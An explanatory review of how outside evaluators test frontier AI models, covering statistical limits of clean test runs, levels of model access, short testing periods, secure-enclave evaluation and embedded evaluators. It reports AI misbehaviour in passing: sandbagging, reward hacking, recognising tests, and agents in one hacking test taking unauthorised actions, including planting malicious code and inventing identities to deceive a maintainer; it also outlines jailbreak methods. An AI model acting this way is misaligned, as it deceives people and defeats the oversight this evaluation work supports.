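# Evaluating frontier AI systems: the obstacles of access, opacity and context

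## What an evaluation has to establish

An evaluation of an AI model is one or more tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and what harm it might cause. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, answer questions in biology and operate a computer for a user. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing these models partly on test results, so it matters what conclusions those results can support.

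### Models, systems and the people who test them

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first run immense quantities of text, images and audio through the network for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good outputs. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, saving versions called checkpoints along the way. Because the model's abilities come from training rather than a design document, even its developer has to discover them by testing.

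People use a system, which consists of a model and its instructions, tools, harness and safeguards. The harness (some authors say "scaffolding") is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and a loop in which to act. Safeguards are measures against harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, monitors and account checks. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. The same model can run in both a homework helper and an agent with access to a company's servers. Its deployment context, meaning the users, language, tools, instructions, safeguards and stakes involved, is very different in the two cases.

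A model's developer tests it first. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities and then the measures meant to contain them, and outsiders can support either stage. These outsiders, called third-party evaluators, test the developer's models or review its safety claims. Some belong to government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others work for independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research, or at universities. A recent variant is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would take roughly this kind of role. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many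 safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

Evaluators can test a model during training, before release or after release. Tests of training checkpoints give early warning of problems. Pre-release tests cover something close to the product and inform the decision to launch. Tests after release cover the product itself, and real users put it in situations that no tester thought of, but by then failures can cause real harm.

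### Can it, does it, and do the defences hold?

Three kinds of claim come out of all this testing, and a test that suits one of them can be useless for another.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) roughly defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. Most of the difficulty is in making the model try, which requires good tools, a generous budget and no refusals. Drawing out the strongest performance, or the worst behaviour, that a system can produce is called elicitation. It sometimes requires lowering the model's safeguards. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside tests of its models' hacking skills do this on purpose, and so do not show how the public product ordinarily behaves.

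A propensity is what a model tends to do without being pushed. A model that can explain how to make a bioweapon but declines to do so has the capability without the propensity. Heavy pushing spoils this measurement, because a model's behavior after an hour of coaxing mostly shows the effect of the coaxing. The evaluator needs ordinary-looking situations in which the model could misbehave but nobody has asked it to. These situations should also avoid evaluation awareness, where the model recognizes that it is being tested.

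An evaluation of safeguards has to test the system in the configuration that will ship, with its defences switched on, against an attacker as skilled and well equipped as the ones the developer worries about. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that experts at UK AISI found a single attack pattern that drew prohibited hacking content out of GPT-5.5 across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that preserved the pattern from one turn to the next. A tester who had submitted the same requests without the attack pattern and received refusals would have had a much weaker basis for calling the safeguards sound.

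Confusing these claims leads evaluators to draw wrong conclusions with confidence. For example, a model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero on a test of pathogen knowledge, even if it knows the answers. The playbook covers capability, safeguards and comparisons between models, and a footnote leaves open how outsiders should test propensities. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models already requires providers to examine propensities as well as capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

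### From a sample of runs to a prediction

Every claim based on an evaluation relies on the same kind of inference. Evaluators run one version of a system a limited number of times under test conditions, then predict what it will do on other occasions, in other conditions and perhaps after an update. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three requirements for such a prediction. The sample must be large enough to separate signal from noise. The test inputs must represent what the system will meet in use. Good results must also carry over to inputs that differ from those in the test, so that a pass reflects some lasting property of the model rather than a learned response to familiar phrasings.

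The prediction can be wrong in two directions. A false negative occurs when a test misses a danger the system has. The usual cause is weak elicitation. In a UK AISI test of hacking skills that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A test stopped at 10 million would have underrated the model. Another possible cause is sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

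A false positive is a test result that indicates a property the system does not have. The standard example is reward hacking, where a model scores well through a shortcut without doing what the task was meant to measure. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes were reward hacks, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

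The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A false positive may delay a useful product, while a false negative may release a dangerous one. Kaur uses the ratio of these harms to calculate how much evidence is needed. If a regulator considers a missed danger a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and initially thinks danger and safety equally likely, the test must shift the odds a hundredfold towards safety. If the dangerous version would fail in 1% of runs and the acceptable one in 0.5%, this shift requires 915 runs without a failure.

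One genuine, reproducible failure proves that a model can fail, but no number of passes proves that it can't, because the next prompt, tool or budget might bring the failure out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that evaluations therefore cannot set an upper bound on capability, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the model's limit. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) had described this point as commonplace. How much it matters depends on the threat. If the worry is human misuse, evaluators need only match what human misusers could elicit. If the worry is a model acting on its own, the model might use abilities that no evaluator found.

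The asymmetry concerns what is possible. Kaur shows that clean results can still be evidence about rates, although people sometimes take the asymmetry to mean that such results are worthless. Suppose again that the feared failure rate is 1% and the acceptable one is 0.5%. In 520 runs, we would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Seeing no failures is then strong evidence for the lower rate, and even a single failure is mild evidence for it, since we would expect more failures at the higher rate.

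### What 300 clean runs are worth

How strong the evidence is can be worked out from a short piece of algebra. Say the system fails in a fraction *p* of runs. One run comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator asks how large *p* could be before so clean a record would count as a surprise, and by convention draws the line at a 5% chance:

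(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If a system completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A system that fails once in every hundred runs would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about ten thousand failures.

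The rule comes from medicine, where trials often end without any cases of a feared side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with stressing that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same check applies equally to AI evaluations, because an unnoticed failure is counted as a pass.

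The rule also rests on two assumptions, the first of which is that the runs are independent. Test prompts often come in families, with many paraphrases of a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well will probably handle the others well too. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. For 300 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent runs and raises the bound from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model where the dependence is serious. By the same logic, a hundred messages from an expert attacker who adapts each one to the last reply count as one trial.

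The runs must also be representative of real use, because the bound holds only for the distribution of situations they were drawn from. A system could pass every test run and still fail in almost every real conversation if the test left out the situations where it fails. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the test prompts imitate attackers, while the queries were a sample of ordinary use, so the difference is only limited evidence that the prompts are unrealistic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

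### The gap between tests and use

The report by Bengio and colleagues gives the fullest account of how well the inference from test results to real-world behaviour holds in practice. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the report, which reviews evidence from before December 2025. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

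Tests tend to overstate how useful AI systems are. In one study the report cites, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Some models were also trained on the test questions, and most developers do not track or disclose this.

Evaluations tend to miss risks. Researchers trained language models to sound warm and found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. Other researchers got past safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected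 before release. They also warn that risks are not necessarily low just because red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, finds none, especially when the testers had little access or few resources. This warning applies to other kinds of evaluation too.

Three obstacles account for much of this gap, and each weakens a different step of the inference. Context makes it harder to infer how a system will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations examine isolated prompts and responses, without the interface, patterns of interaction or particular user that shape real deployments. It is hard to choose a representative sample of test cases when nobody has described the range of real uses.

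Because AI models are opaque, evaluators cannot make up for a thin sample of tests by working out from a model's weights what it will do. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds of reliability. Evaluators therefore have to generalise from behaviour, including the written reasoning (or chain of thought) that many models produce while working towards an answer. Behaviour alone may not distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that is holding back.

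Limited access gives outside evaluators a worse sample of a model's behaviour. The level of access determines how many runs they can make, on which version and with which safeguards removed. It also determines whether they see only outputs (black-box access), some internal signals as well (grey-box), or everything inside the model, with the power to change it (white-box). Outsiders also seldom know what was in the training data, so they cannot easily tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. A careful outside test of the public model may therefore not cover the model that carries the most risk.

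## Obtaining access to the model, to information and to time

An outsider who wants to test more than the public product has to ask the developer for access. METR (2026) listed what OpenAI provided for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account before it was published.

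According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access is often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator has to negotiate into access to the model, information about it, and time. A shortage of one can make the others less useful. For example, permission to retrain a model is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week.

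### The case against black-box testing

Much of the present debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside audits of the leading closed models consisted mostly of sending prompts and reading the replies. The paper argues that auditors working this way can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. A developer who knows the test prompts can also correct the replies to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself is little help, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

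Auditors with access to the model's internals can also use gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input, or in each weight, would shift the output. They can follow the gradients step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Auditors can fine-tune the model too (train it a little further on their own examples) to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

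Casper and colleagues illustrate a third advantage with a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. Auditors with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery. If they could show that the model's internal states contain no information about whether the user is liberal or conservative, they would have stronger evidence that it does not tailor its answers. Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, which help auditors decide where to look.

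*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access, which it treats as the necessary minimum. Black-box tests examine the actual system, work on any type of model and are easy to repeat. The paper even claims that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong for frontier models, which behave differently in different harnesses and sometimes recognise tests. Still, a flaw inside a model only matters if it can affect what the model does, and black-box tests measure that directly. The two papers are largely compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The remaining dispute is over when deeper access is worthwhile.

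Later work has mostly extended the case for deeper access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful capabilities regardless of how the model is deployed, although they concede that the same model can behave very differently across applications. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on open-weight models in which researchers altered the weights or internal states and uncovered capabilities that prompting had missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that such methods help is indirect for closed models, which matter most.

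### What each level of access allows

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they receive and how much time they have.

At AL1 the evaluator has black-box access before release. This includes considerably more than a paying customer gets, with training checkpoints, the model's written reasoning, the option to turn off the filters, and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Comparing that version with the public one shows whether the public model is able to do what it refuses to do. AL1 is enough for question sets, agent tasks, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that search by trial and error, and attacks developed on another model. It does not allow tests that use the numbers underlying the model's output.

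AL2 adds some of those numbers, beginning with log-probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Software usually reports the logarithm of each token's probability, and adding these logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole text. Suppose that a model would write a particular forbidden sentence once in 100,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a black-box evaluator would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can request the log-probabilities of a chosen text can calculate the sentence's probability from a single pass through the model. However, the calculation covers only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer can be worded in countless ways,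 so log-probabilities reduce the need for sampling but do not remove it.

Evaluators at AL2 can also fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it samples tokens and see how the filters score each message. Fine-tuning is a strong test of whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. AL2 still rules out attacks that need gradients and most study of the model's internal states.

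AL3 removes these limits. Evaluators can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. They can also use gradients, access the filters directly, and train the model with a loss function they choose (the measure of error that training reduces). This lets them build gradient-based attacks and look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately performing below its ability.

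Evaluators also receive more information at each access level. At AL1, they receive the system prompt, a list of the model's tools, the topics the developer excluded from the training data, information on how well the filters perform, and brief assertions about the internal tests. AL2 adds a detailed account of how the developer ran those tests, and AL3 adds the full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data. Even brief answers can be useful. For GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. But outsiders often cannot verify such answers, so any errors the developer has made carry over into their conclusions.

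Papers use these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list it among the methods that need at least indirect white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the AL1 to AL3 scale but moves the raw written reasoning and the system prompt from AL1 up to AL2. A report that says only "grey-box" or "AL2" therefore leaves readers unsure what the evaluator could do, so it is better to list the actual permissions.

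### How long evaluators get

Evaluators can run their existing tests in a week or two. Charnock and colleagues say that even three weeks is usually too short to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a harness suited to the model or repeat failed runs. They treat 20 business days as the minimum even for AL1.

Most published periods are shorter. miclchen collected them for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. Most come from system cards, the reports developers publish alongside their models. The table's final row comes from Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

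| Model and release date | Evaluator | Published test period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week | METR report, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | Both, via miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access four weeks before release | METR report, via miclchen |
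| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR report, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints | System card, via miclchen |
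| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | Ticong |

These rows are a convenience sample. Many developers do not publish how long evaluators had access, and one evaluator's period is little guide to the others'. OpenAI lists outside tests of GPT-5.5 by Irregular, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes, but miclchen found an access period only for SecureBio. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol describes its access in detail but does not say how long it lasted. Access periods have not always been this short. OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, more than two months before its launch, although it did not say how long any one tester had.

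Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a short testing period can limit an evaluation. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception and sabotage, received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and it decided not to give any formal assessment. Other evaluators in that position might run their standard tests and publish a pass, which would look more reassuring than no assessment but provide little more information.

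Evaluators who start earlier may be testing a model that the developer is still changing. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the one described to it as the representative launch candidate. An evaluator in this situation has to take the developer's word that the tested version matches the released one.

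### Why developers hold back

Some of developers' reasons for restricting access are good. Hurel and colleagues, who ran workshops for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, list seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work ends.

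Theft of the weights is the most serious risk of giving evaluators access to a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. The usual remedy is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let evaluators work through an interface, or to bring evaluators into a secure room on site. As a precedent for on-site inspection, Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. Some developers have since begun to bring in outsiders with access close to an employee's.

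Trade secrets can leak even when the weights stay put. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. In the last step of a typical language model, the network multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, **h**, by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

**z** = *W***h**

The vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens while *d* is only several thousand, and every list of scores is a mixture of the same *d* columns of *W*. An outsider who collects somewhat more than *d* such lists can calculate how many independent directions they span, which gives *d*, the width of the network. Log-probabilities are these scores shifted by a constant, so they reveal nearly as much. One remedy is the rule of least privilege, under which evaluators receive only what their role requires. Casper and colleagues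 add that developers need a way to object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate, because it is not obvious in advance which outputs are harmless to share. They think a small subset of the weights would probably be safe to share, while certain products of weights and activations could let an outsider reconstruct parameters.

The model versions most useful for testing are also the most dangerous if misused. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one could leak the attacks that worked. Charnock and colleagues recommend vetting, temporary accounts, separation of duties and logs of each person's actions. These measures would not stop every accident. Ticong describes a UK AISI test of hacking skills in which the testers had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards. AI agents took 19 unauthorised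 actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. Preventing this kind of accident requires better containment, and Anthropic paused some external hacking tests while it tightened its own containment.

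Contracts deal with much of the remaining risk, but they can limit what the public learns. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its agreements, which require evaluators to get written approval before publishing and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR says OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

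Outside testing also takes up staff time, for which Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms that reduce negotiation. Delays to release are harder to avoid. The researchers propose that developers who cannot give evaluators more days could offer log-probabilities, which give precise results from fewer runs, or more background information. However, they also say that evaluators usually need more time to make use of deeper access. The delay has no technical fix, and it is a real disadvantage for a developer racing its competitors.

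### Testing a model without handing it over

Technical remedies try to let evaluators run computations on a model that they cannot copy. The simplest is a structured interface, in which the developer runs the model on its own servers and accepts commands beyond ordinary prompts, such as requests to fine-tune the model on given data or return a layer's activations. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access if evaluators can run any process they like on the model without seeing its parameters directly. In one proposed version, the developer first gives the evaluator complete access to a mock model. The evaluator writes and debugs the test on the mock, then submits the code for the developer to run on the real model. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was an early, narrow example of a structured interface. Casper and colleagues considered it an open research problem to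 design one that is both flexible and secure.

A structured interface still requires the evaluator to trust the developer. The developer can see the test prompts and might let them end up in its training data, and it could run a different model from the one it promised. Secure enclaves address both problems. An enclave is a protected area of a computer. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's digital signature. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of all the software it has loaded, and signs the hash. In a step called attestation, the user checks the signed hash before sending any data, to confirm that the expected software, and nothing else, is running on a genuine chip.

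Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use an enclave to hide the evaluator's prompts from the developer and the developer's weights from the evaluator. The two parties first gather their material and confirm that they want to work together. Six steps follow:

1. One party rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off and no other privilege.
2. Both parties request the signed fingerprint and compare it with the software they agreed on.
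3. If their code has to fit together, each uploads a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and scoring code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code with the secret parts blacked out. A program certifies that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
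6. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they chose.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tried an earlier form of this with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024, using only the outdated model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Its prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a private safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff at AVERI, an independent auditing institute, encrypted the prompts and judged the outputs. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

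The pilot showed that the procedure works, but with some important gaps. Google's engineers could not rewrite the model's code using only public components, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce every piece of the enclave's software, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation. An enclave's security depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer, so AVERI had to place some trust in the company it was hiding its prompts from. The test was also black-box, so the pilot protected the benchmark but did not give AVERI a deeper look at the model.

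Legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing power, at least on a single chip, where Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%. The largest models need many connected chips, a setup the pilot left for future work. Companies already sell a simpler form of the technology. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs language models in protected virtual machines and lets customers verify which version of the model is answering.

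*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an architecture for deeper tests. Confidential-computing hardware, such as an enclave, would hold the model. A standard interface would give evaluators signals from inside the model without revealing its parameters, and everything leaving the enclave would pass through a checkpoint that limits how much anyone could extract. An evaluator could, for instance, have the interface search the activations for signs of hidden knowledge and take away only the scores. The paper describes the hardware layer as ready for production use, but the interface is only a design that still needs to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same gap between what secure infrastructure is possible and what developers have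 put in place.

### Testing without the developer's help

Many researchers have no agreement with a developer and must use the public product. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and automated enforcement may be unable to distinguish researchers from attackers. Researchers can lose their accounts halfway through a study, and some fear legal action if they publish.

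Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue over research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect such researchers from account suspension, for example by letting an independent body vouch for them. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already promise not to take legal action against people who report flaws. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues also proposed standard flaw reports and a way to send each report to every developer affected, since an attack on one model often works on others.

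A safe harbour would make testing the public product less risky, but it would not provide a helpful-only version, log-probabilities or access to the model before launch. Hurel and colleagues, citing the 2024 proposal, note that some companies allow almost no outside access to their non-public models.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid most of these problems. Evaluators can run them on their own computers for as long as they like, keep their prompts secret, and use every AL3 method that needs only the model. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 this way, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists both with "no company involvement".

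Even when developers release a model's weights, they may keep their training data and internal test results private. Some tests are also too expensive for outsiders to run. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve. OpenAI judged that few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure to do the same, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. Evaluators also need time before release, because once the weights are public, attackers can study them as freely as evaluators can, and the developer cannot recall the model if evaluators find a problem.

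### From courtesy to obligation

Access that depends on goodwill can disappear quickly. Ticong reports that in 2025 Anthropic was giving government testers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without letting UK AISI test it first. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. On 12 October the British government said UK AISI would keep its early access, according to *UK to keep testing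 OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The responsible minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to promise that the arrangement would last.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is meant to make access depend less on companies' goodwill. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the code doesn't explain what each involves. Charnock and colleagues match the three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, every signatory owes evaluators at least black-box access before release, a version of the model with few safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. They think companies could already offer AL2 without significant security risks.

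Parts of this reading are inferred. For example, the code explicitly requires companies to provide the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and those versions' written reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies should provide the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. They acknowledge that others may interpret the code differently, and that following best practice is not always enough to comply.

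The code is most concrete about time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Of the periods in the table for models released after the code appeared, only METR's access to GPT-5 comes close. It began four weeks before launch, although the testing took three weeks. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended time. These periods show that, through April 2026, developers were not routinely giving outside evaluators 20 business days. They do not prove that anyone broke the code, because "most" allows for exceptions and other evaluators may have had longer.

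## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

The access levels described so far concern the model. An evaluator with every AL3 permission could still know little about how the developer trained the model, where the developer's staff use it, or who reads the alerts when it misbehaves. In 2026, several evaluators began working inside the companies to find out.

### What tests of a finished model leave out

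Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because some of the most severe failures could happen while only the company's staff are using a model, often long before the public gets it. For example, a model with goals its developers did not intend might tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo Research adds that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

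Risk also depends on the procedures around a model. Suppose a developer monitors the agents that write its code but not the ones that run its training experiments. Monitoring both would reduce the danger without changing the model's test scores. To find the gap, an evaluator needs a list of the company's internal deployments to compare with what the monitors cover.

Evaluation awareness makes the company's own records more valuable. If a model behaves well in tests partly because it recognises them, an evaluator may learn more from records of what the model did during training and ordinary work, which only the developer has. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how an embedded evaluator could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees.

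### A pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was an early step in this direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. It assessed each company as a whole, over the period from 16 February to 16 March, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically whether or not a release is near.

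Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR could therefore examine internal systems that ordinary outside tests don't cover. The companies have also given METR free tokens to run its evaluations and research.

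METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The agreements did not give companies the right to approve this report. METR sent out a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to comments. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed the company's approval to publish.

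METR acknowledges the pilot's weak points. Until a company approved the disclosure of its non-public information, it could leave without the public learning of it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company dropped out, or why. METR mentioned redactions only where it subjectively judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report is of limited use for judging which of them has the best safeguards.

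### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so evaluators would see that information and publish reasoned conclusions.

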